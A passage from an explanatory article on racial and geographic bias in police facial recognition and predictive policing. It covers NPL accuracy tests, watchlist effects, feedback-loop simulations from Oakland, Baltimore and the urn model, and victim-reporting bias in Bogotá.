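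| Searches that returned a false match | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all the false matches for Black people involved women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed about 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. An auditor who looked only at false matches could report no difference between groups or a hundredfold difference, depending on the threshold.

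These findings depended on having a balanced group of volunteers. If NPL had recruited 401 people in proportion to the population of England and Wales, only about 16 would have been Black. With the error rates above, the overall rate of false matches at 0.80 would have been about 0.7% instead of 2.7%.

NPL's results don't show why the software makes more errors for some groups. A shortage of training images may be one cause, but the design of the software may also matter. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the site that its upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias and one of them had replaced the technology for locating faces in a picture.

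### Who appears in the results

A false match in this kind of search doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the picture. It affects someone in the database, whom police may now treat as a suspect. NPL therefore also estimated who would appear as the top result if the pictures that police searched with had the same mix of people as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, the calculation gives these shares:

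| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top results |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When NPL gave all six groups equal weight among the searches, Black women made up 37% of the false top results and white men 4%. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the results more than the bias of the algorithm. Both estimates used the balanced test database, so they don't measure the effect of whose photos are in the real database.

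### How the police and the Home Office responded

The Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every match, and that officers must find other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

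Other officials were less reassured. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, described a "concerning in-built bias".

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation with the Guardian, reports that police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. They had raised the threshold for a potential match to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's summary of the investigation.

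That drop is much larger than NPL's test would suggest, since the software still found 92% of true matches at 0.90. Some of the lost leads were presumably false. But the volunteers' photos were also sharp and well framed, while police often search with poor pictures, which lower the scores of even true matches. A test set with the right mix of people can therefore still differ from real searches in photo quality.

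The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match is not evidence and that a few had relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This weakens the Home Office's main defense, which depends on officers checking each match properly. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

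The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found every true match and returned no false ones across a wide range of thresholds. Even perfect software can find only people whose photos police hold. Suppose cameras film 100 offenders from each of two groups, and police have custody photos of 60 from group A and 30 from group B. The software would correctly identify 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and an auditor would find no errors. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes more people to these searches.

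### Watchlists on the street

In live face recognition, cameras scan passersby and compare them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Suppose 50,000 members of each group pass a camera, including 40 people from group A and 10 from group B who are on the watchlist. The software recognizes 90% of listed people in both groups and gives a false alert for one in 10,000 others. It will produce about 41 alerts for group A (36 true and 5 false) and 14 for group B (9 true and 5 false). The error rates are equal, but officers will stop members of group A about three times as often. If the police compiled the watchlist from records that cover group A's offenses more fully, the stops will reproduce that difference.

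An unbalanced watchlist can also make error rates unequal. The software usually confuses people with others of the same ethnicity and sex, so a passerby is more likely to be falsely matched if the list contains more people from their group. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in ten million for each listed person from the passerby's group and zero for each listed person from another group. If the list has 5,000 people from group A and 5,000 from group B, the false alert rate is 1 in 2,000 for both groups. If it has 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B, the rate is 1 in 1,250 for A and 1 in 5,000 for B.

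In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, written for the National Physical Laboratory, Mansfield (2023) estimated how the make-up of a watchlist affects false alerts from the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. At a lenient threshold of 0.56, with a list of 10,000 people whose make-up matched the Met's arrests, the false alert rate was about 1 in 1,000 for Black men and 1 in 5,800 for white men. With a list of 1,000 matched to arrests in South Wales, it was 1 in 84,000 for Black men and 1 in 32,000 for white men. A shorter list alone would have reduced both rates by the same proportion, so the reversal comes from the make-up of the lists. These estimates are rough because only 17 volunteers had false matches at that threshold.

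The National Physical Laboratory's later *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) did not make this adjustment. The testers used a balanced list of 180,000 faces and scaled the error rates down to shorter lists by length alone. They judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, where only three volunteers had false alerts, too few to establish a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in police guidance. With a list of 1,800, the rate was within the limit and NPL judged the software equitable. But if Black women made up a third of a real list instead of a sixth, their rate would be roughly twice NPL's estimate.

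### False alerts in live use

Mansfield recommended that police use a threshold of at least 0.6 with the NEC software. At 0.6, seven volunteers had false matches. None was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras. Mansfield judged the imbalance not statistically significant, and a police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported that some settings produced no significant differences between groups.

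The Met's live results at that threshold suggest a difference remains. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. But the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black. Even if half the people who passed the cameras were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance only about 5% of the time. The cause could be the software, the make-up of the watchlists or both.

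The Met emphasizes how rare these errors are. It made 962 arrests from its deployments over the year, none after a false alert, and officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* credits the technology with catching people suspected of rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. With 99.5% of alerts correct, false matches can account for very little of any disparity in whom officers stop. Such a disparity would depend mainly on who is on the watchlist and where the police put the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) says that the Met's use of the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. The low number of false alerts does not refute this claim.

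Police have continued to expand their use of live face recognition. Over 470,000 people passed the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon during a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, and the force planned to install more cameras in the West End by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false match is too few to compare error rates between groups. In November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

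## How does biased enforcement come to look like accurate prediction?

Agencies usually test a forecasting system by comparing its predictions with later records. A system that has learned to predict more offenses by one group will pass this test if officials keep monitoring that group more closely, even if the groups behave the same way.

### Two groups that behave alike

Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, and nobody commits more than one offense a year. In each group, 1,000 people have a 50% chance of committing an offense, so they commit about 500, and the other 9,000 commit another 500. Police detect 60% of the offenses in group A and 30% of those in group B.

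| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses by the 1,000 high-risk people | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded offenses by the high-risk people | 300 | 150 |
| Recorded risk among the high-risk people | 30% | 15% |
| Recorded risk among the other 9,000 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Recorded risk in the whole group | 6% | 3% |
| People whose recorded risk is above 20% | 1,000 | 0 |

A developer trains a model on these records. Even if the records omit group membership, the model can use a detail such as home address to score high-risk people at 30% in group A and 15% in group B. If the police flag everyone who scores above 20%, they flag 1,000 people in group A and nobody in group B.

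An auditor then checks the scores against the next year's records, which the police produced with the same detection rates. The scores are perfectly calibrated to these records, since 30% of the people who scored 30% have a recorded offense and the other scores match just as well.

The auditor will notice that the system flags 10% of group A and none of group B. But the police can reply that group A's recorded offense rate is twice as high and that its riskiest members are twice as likely to have a recorded offense, and the auditor will find nothing in the records to contradict them.

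If the police lowered the cut-off to 10%, they would flag the 1,000 high-risk people in each group, as they would if they knew everyone's true risk. Yet the recorded hit rates would be 30% for group A and 15% for group B. Under the outcome test, this gap suggests that the police are targeting group B on weaker grounds. An auditor who tried to fix the apparent bias by raising group B's cut-off could bring back the original disparity.

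### Risk scores checked against arrests

Courts in most US states use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial or how to sentence people. The scores are meant to predict reoffending, but developers train and test them on new arrests. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much offending is missing from arrest records.

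They calculated four such scores for 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, then compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. On average, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of the scale, depending on the score, which looks like a modest bias.

But people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offenses. Zilka and colleagues estimated each group's total offenses with the formula

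offenses = arrests ÷ arrest rate

Ten arrests imply 50 offenses if police make an arrest for 20% of a group's offenses, and 100 if they make one for 10%. The arrest rates came from two national surveys. In one, people report their own drug use and drunk driving; in the other, crime victims describe the offender and say whether police made an arrest. The researchers distributed the estimated undetected offenses among the people in their sample and matched those people again, this time on all offenses. The gap between Black and white people's scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

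The scores count past arrests, so if two people behave alike and police are more likely to arrest one of them, that person tends to get a higher score. An auditor who compares only people with equal arrests removes most of this difference before measuring anything. The estimated gap is uncertain because national arrest rates may not apply to one Texas county and nobody knows who committed the undetected offenses.

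Bias in arrests doesn't always run in the same direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Most of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

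For those offenses, a score trained on arrests could understate the risk for Black offenders. An auditor who assumed that police records always exaggerate minority offending would correct the score in the wrong direction. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) therefore proposes testing how a fairness result changes under different assumptions about undetected offenses.

### Drug crime in Oakland

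Records also depend on where police patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied what happens when a forecasting algorithm is trained on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They chose drug crimes because health surveys estimate drug use independently of police records.

They began with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents whose age, sex, race, income and home location match the census. They used a 2011 national survey to estimate the probability that a person with a given profile had used illegal drugs in the past year. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city and similar across racial groups. According to Whitcher's *Quantifying Injustice*, it was slightly higher for white people than for others, at just over 15%.

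In the police records, by contrast, drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and many have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac fed the police records into PredPol's published algorithm, the one tested in the Los Angeles trial, and produced a forecast for every day of 2011. Police who followed the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The algorithm mostly flagged places that already had many recorded drug crimes. If the police had kept patrolling as before, the forecasts would probably have looked accurate when checked against the next day's drug records.

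In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find more crime where they spend more time. They added 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged place and used the enlarged records in later forecasts. The extra crimes widened the gap between the predicted crime rate in flagged places and the rate elsewhere. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data used to produce its later outputs.

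The study has clear limits. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, which few outsiders had seen. The 20% figure was an assumption. National survey answers may not reflect drug use in Oakland, and people don't always use drugs at home.

Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She says about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes. Street dealing could still explain some of the concentration in the records, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference. She also notes that the second simulation doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if police started with representative records, finding extra crimes only in the flagged places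 would make the records unrepresentative.

### A feedback loop in an urn

PredPol's founders adapted their algorithm from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the journalist Caroline Haskins's explanation of why the method worked better for earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police, by contrast, observe crime mainly where they go.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to show what this difference can do. One officer patrols either neighborhood A or neighborhood B each day. An urn contains balls marked A and B, which represent the crimes on record. Each day follows the same steps:

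1. The officer draws a ball at random, patrols the neighborhood marked on it and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball with the same mark goes into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers nothing, the urn stays the same.

Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance of discovering a crime in either neighborhood. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Neighborhood patrolled | Crime discovered | Urn at the end of the day | Chance of patrolling A next |
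|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 A, 1 B | 50% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 2 A, 1 B | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 2 A, 1 B | 67% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 3 A, 1 B | 75% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 3 A, 2 B | 60% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 4 A, 2 B | 67% |

Over five days, an officer patrolled neighborhood A four times and neighborhood B once. The resulting records make A seem to have twice as much crime as B, but they mostly reflect where the officer patrolled.

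When the crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of the two neighborhoods ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

A longer history makes the outcome less random but preserves any bias it contains. If past policing left 60 A balls and 30 B balls, A's share will most likely settle between 57% and 76%, and will average 67% over many runs. The officer will never learn that the neighborhoods have the same amount of crime. On average, the loop neither increases nor corrects the original bias in this case.

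The loop is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B will eventually receive almost every patrol. Ensign and colleagues wanted to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52% of them.

The drift can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each kind, B gets only about 56% of the patrols after 20,000 days, according to a rough calculation that ignores chance. The drift is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or when old records drop out of the data.

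Ensign and colleagues tested a faster version with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They started each area with as many balls as it had recorded drug incidents, and used the survey estimates of drug use to set how many crimes an officer would discover there. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

| Oakland area | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated drug crimes per day |
|---|---|---|
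| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. The researchers simulated 1,000 days of patrols divided between the first area and one of the others. When only crimes discovered by officers were added to the urn, the simulations converged on sending every patrol to the first area. An allocation proportional to estimated drug crime would have sent it 57% of patrols when paired with the second area and 61% when paired with the random one.

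### How public reports dampen the loop

Residents also report crimes to the police, and they can do so even when the officer is in the other neighborhood. These reports give the system some information about the neighborhood without a patrol.

If the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates and their residents report the same share of crimes, those reports gradually remove the starting bias. Even if the urn starts with 60 A balls and 30 B balls, each neighborhood will eventually get half the patrols.

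If crime rates differ between areas, using residents' reports reduces the error but doesn't remove it. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols when it is paired with the second area, although the correct share is 57%. When the first area is paired with the random area, it gets 66% instead of 61%. These errors are far smaller than those from sending every patrol to one place. The improvement depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at the same rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't.

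They also simulated PredPol's own algorithm, which learned from the previous 180 days of incidents. The share of patrols it sent to each area varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value. Adding a large number of public reports did not reliably solve the problem.

### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. Suppose an officer makes 900 patrols in neighborhood A and 100 in neighborhood B, and finds a crime on half the patrols in each. The raw records contain 450 crimes in A and 50 in B. If the police then keep 10% of the discoveries from A and 90% of those from B, 45 remain from each.

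In the urn, the officer does this by drawing a second ball after each discovery. The officer adds the new ball only if the second ball's mark differs from the first ball's. The more balls an area has, the more of its discoveries the officer discards. Police can filter the data before it reaches the forecasting software, so they don't need to change the software. Public reports don't need this filter, since they don't depend on the patrols. In the simulations, the corrected urn converged on the correct shares. PredPol's corrected forecasts also varied noisily around those shares.

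The correction assumes that an officer on patrol is equally likely to record a crime in either neighborhood. Suppose half the patrols again encounter a crime, but officers record 60% of these crimes in A and 30% in B. The raw records contain 270 crimes in A and 15 in B. After filtering, 27 remain from A and about 13.5 from B, so A still appears to have twice as much crime. The correction adjusts for how often officers visit a neighborhood but not for how they behave there. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might not work if discoveries don't reflect true crime rates.

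### Why an audit at one date misses the drift

Suppose again that half the patrols in each neighborhood discover a crime, and that an auditor could examine the system on any of three dates. Crime remains equal across the neighborhoods throughout, but patrols gradually shift toward A.

| | Early date | Middle date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in A, out of 1,000 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
| Forecast share of crime in A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
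| Crimes discovered in A | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| Crimes discovered in B | 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Share of discovered crimes in A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Discoveries per patrol in either area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At every date, the forecast matches the records and patrols are equally productive in both neighborhoods. An auditor who arrived at the late date would find an accurate system with equal hit rates. The police would have no reason to change anything, because moving a patrol from A to B would not lead to more discoveries.

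An auditor who compared the three dates would notice the drift. The patrol counts could also reveal the problem, even at a single date. If nine times as many patrols produce nine times as many discoveries, the neighborhoods probably have similar amounts of crime. But an auditor who receives only the forecasts and the recorded crimes can't compare discoveries with patrols.

### Comparing two kinds of forecast in Baltimore

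Police used maps of past crime long before they bought forecasting software. In *hot-spot policing*, analysts mark places where crime has recently been common, and commanders send more officers there. These maps could create the same feedback loop, so evidence of the loop in predictive policing doesn't show that it is worse than the older method.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's published algorithm with two hot-spot maps over 300 days of simulated policing. One map used the past month of crimes, which is closer to ordinary practice. The other used a much longer history, to match the data given to PredPol.

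Each morning, the simulation assigned officers to neighborhoods according to the forecast. It gave each officer in a neighborhood a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. With k officers, the probability that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

One officer would therefore detect 50% of crimes, two would detect 75% and three would detect 87.5%. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's forecast. In half the settings, the data also included public reports, and each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. The researchers also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), which made eight settings. They ran each one 20 times.

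PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, as officers using it detected the largest share of crimes over the whole period. To measure racial fairness, the researchers compared neighborhoods where the largest group was Black with those where it was white. PredPol had the smallest gap in police numbers in five settings, and the smallest gap in police numbers relative to crime in six.

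PredPol's advantage tended to shrink over time, and by the last day the long-history map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. Police became less equally distributed between individual neighborhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the short-history map and in three with the long-history map. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most of the study's measures, although racial gaps in police numbers usually grew faster with the short-history map. An agency that tested the methods only at the beginning, or only on their 300-day averages, could miss these changes.

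The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. When the researchers used all crimes, PredPol's patrols shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings. Several of the neighborhoods most often over-policed relative to their crime, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, even when the shift was toward white ones.

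These findings depend on the strong assumption that the city's crime records were a complete account of crime. The simulation could therefore measure the bias that a forecast adds to the records, but not bias already in them. If Baltimore's police had recorded a larger share of crimes in Black neighborhoods, the simulation would have counted the extra patrols there as a proper response to crime. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also assumed that every crime was equally likely to be reported and that patrols did not change how much crime took place.

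### Would a real system have this loop?

The Oakland, urn and Baltimore results all come from simulations. In the Los Angeles trial, the software kept choosing the same blocks, but a sound forecast would do the same if crime there were persistently high. The strength of the feedback loop in practice depends on what gets recorded and how patrols affect crime.

Vendors argue that they leave out the records most open to police bias. MacDonald, speaking for PredPol in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, said the company does not predict drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". PredPol's Los Angeles forecasts used burglaries and car crime, which police usually learn about from victims. In the urn model, there is no feedback loop if every record comes from the public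 and patrols don't affect what people report.

If PredPol doesn't predict drug crimes, that is a good reason not to treat the Oakland simulation as a forecast of what it would do with burglary. Lum accepts that the company may not predict drug crimes, but says that her argument applies to any police data that covers some places more fully than others. Leaving out drug arrests also doesn't make the remaining records complete, because victims in some places may be less willing to call the police.

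Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much bias it takes to matter. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, simulated officers who recorded crimes as more or less serious than they were. According to Semsar and colleagues, officers had to downgrade a substantial share of crimes before the model's estimates changed noticeably, but upgrading had a noticeable effect at 10%. This suggests that a forecast can tolerate some recording errors, but the simulation didn't measure how large those errors are in a real police department.

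Deterrence could also weaken the loop or reverse it. Suppose a patrol discovers one offense that nobody would have reported, but prevents two burglaries that the victims would have reported. The neighborhood's recorded crime falls by one, so the system will tend to send fewer patrols there later. Jabri found that serious crime dropped by nearly 30% in marked boxes. An effect like that could matter a great deal, but none of the three simulations includes deterrence.

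Deterrence probably weakens the loop less for drug possession. Few people report that offense, so a patrol can easily add more records than it prevents. The simulations are therefore more convincing for offenses that police find mainly by looking for them than for offenses that victims report and patrols deter.

### Unlawful policing behind the records

The examples so far assume that every recorded offense took place, but police sometimes record offenses that never happened. If officers in the opening example recorded 100 innocent people in group A as offenders, the group's recorded rate would rise from 6% to 7%, although nobody's behavior had changed. A model would learn from these false entries just as it would from any others.

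Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, investigated whether records from periods of police misconduct could have reached predictive policing systems. They call records "dirty data" when corrupt, biased or unlawful practices have shaped them, including planted evidence and manipulated crime statistics. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-monitored reform. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system.

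Chicago provides the strongest evidence that such data was used. Federal investigators found that its police had engaged in unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. During the same years, the department was using its Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting. The factors in the score included arrests for violence, drugs and weapons. The version of the list that the city released in 2017 contained 398,684 people. Richardson and colleagues report that 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

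The list may also have affected later records. In a study of an early version, the research organization RAND compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, a form that officers fill out after a street stop. The list did not reduce their risk of becoming victims of gun violence. The difference in contact cards is evidence that a prediction can lead to more police records about a person, which is one step in a feedback loop. It doesn't establish the whole loop, because the published factors in the score did not include contact cards.

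The evidence elsewhere is less direct. In New Orleans, the Justice Department found that police had made unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and presentations by city officials indicate that a system from the data company Palantir used police records. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had removed the records produced by those unlawful practices. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found that the sheriff's office had unlawfully targeted Latino drivers. Several police departments in the county tried or used forecasting software and shared data with the sheriff's office, but the researchers could not confirm that the forecasts used the sheriff's records.

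Richardson and colleagues did not measure how much the misconduct changed any system's predictions, so their study establishes only a risk of bias. It still weakens the claim that leaving out drug offenses and traffic citations is enough to clean the data, because officers also decide whether to record an incident as a crime and how serious to call it. Los Angeles police wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015. The department was already working with PredPol by then, though there is no evidence that the company's forecasts used those records.

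### Using forecasts to study the police

Researchers can also use a forecasting model to look for enforcement bias. In 2022, a team at the University of Chicago published a model that predicted reported violent and property crimes in areas about 1,000 feet across, roughly a week ahead. Given one period with a crime and one without, the model assigned a higher risk to the period with the crime about 90% of the time. The team left out drug crimes because records of them were likely to be biased.

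The team modeled arrests separately from reported crimes, then simulated a 10% rise in crime. Arrests tended to rise in the city's wealthier neighborhoods and fall in its poorer ones. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that police under pressure move resources toward wealthier areas.

The researchers found a similar pattern without using the model. Between February and the summer months, reported crime rose by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor parts of Chicago. Arrests per reported crime rose in the wealthier areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers had no direct data on where officers were, so they could not confirm that police had moved. Differences in the kinds of crime committed in summer, or in witnesses' willingness to help, might explain some of the pattern.

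The results could be consistent with those from Oakland, where police recorded far more drug crime in poor neighborhoods than the surveys would suggest. A police department can search a poor neighborhood heavily for drugs and still do too little about the burglaries and assaults that its residents report. Fogliato and colleagues found that arrests for robbery and assault were less common in places with more Black offenders, which fits this explanation.

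The Chicago model's high accuracy did not rule out these differences in enforcement. Its developers warned that biases from uneven reporting and surveillance almost certainly remained in their data, and doubted that any statistical adjustment could reliably remove them.

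## Does using reports from the public instead of arrests remove the bias?

Companies that sell crime forecasts often answer critics by saying that their software learns from victims' reports, not arrests. PredPol says it uses no arrest data, and Azavea, which created a rival product called HunchLab, has said its models forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether this removes the bias. They accept that victims' reports avoid some of the bias in arrests. But if victims in one district report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer, a forecast trained on their reports will underestimate crime there.

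### From a crime to a police record

A crime reported by a victim enters the database only if an officer then decides to record it. The detection rate is therefore a product of two rates:

detection rate = share of crimes that people report × share of those reports that police record

Reports from the public can also be biased, because people's willingness to report crimes and the police's willingness to accept their complaints can vary between places. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, cite research on Kensington, where police readily accepted complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed areas were less willing to report crimes.

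Reporting also varies by offense. In the 2018 US national victim survey, respondents said police knew of 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A forecast that counts all reports equally therefore gives an average robbery about 2.5 times the weight of an average rape or sexual assault.

### The Bogotá simulation

To measure how underreporting affects a forecast, Akpinar and colleagues needed to know how much crime went unreported in each part of a city. Few surveys are that detailed, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

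The researchers divided a map of the city into squares one kilometer wide and simulated six years of crime that matched each district's victimization rate. They deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one copy of a model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. For each of 189 simulated days, they used each copy to identify the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

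The copy trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. The copy trained on reported crimes predicted only 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where victims were least likely to report crimes, and 126.1% in Kennedy, or about 3.3 hot spots too many per day.

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | True crime needed to become a hot spot |
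|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city, but its residents made fewer reports per head than Kennedy's. The last column shows the lowest level of true crime, in crimes per day, at which the model chose a square. The levels are low because the researchers scaled the population down to one-fortieth. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime to be chosen as one in Kennedy. With complete data, this minimum was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

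Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same kind of model that they used for forecasting, so the forecasts had few sources of error besides uneven reporting. Real forecasts would have additional errors. The simulation also left out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it.

### Why later reports confirm the forecast

Suppose a square in Usaquén has 100 crimes a year and a square in Kennedy has 60. At the two districts' reporting rates, police learn of about 13 crimes in the first square and about 17 in the second. The model ranks the Kennedy square higher, and if nothing changes, next year's reports will show the same order.

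If the police moved their patrols to the Usaquén square, they would cover two-thirds more crime. But the share of *reported* crime inside their hot spots would fall, and an auditor would conclude that the forecast had become less accurate. The Los Angeles trial also scored its maps by the reported crimes inside the boxes, so it could not have detected this problem.

Comparing forecasts from several dates can expose a feedback loop, but it won't reveal uneven reporting if the reporting rates stay the same. The forecast for Usaquén would be too low by the same proportion every year.

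### Dividing by the reporting rate

A police force that knew each district's reporting rate could divide the district's forecasts by it, so that 13 reports in Usaquén would count as 100 crimes. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, the number of hot spots in each district generally moved closer to the correct number, but the model still often placed them in the wrong squares.

Dividing the report counts for every square in a district by the same number doesn't change the squares' ranking, which depends partly on luck when few victims report. Suppose two squares each have 20 crimes and 15% of victims report. Police would expect three reports from each square, but they could easily receive one from the first and five from the second. Dividing by 0.15 turns these into about 7 and 33 crimes, so the second square looks five times as dangerous as the first. In Usaquén, the corrected model accepted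 squares with visibly less true crime than the model with complete data did, possibly because some squares happened to produce many reports.

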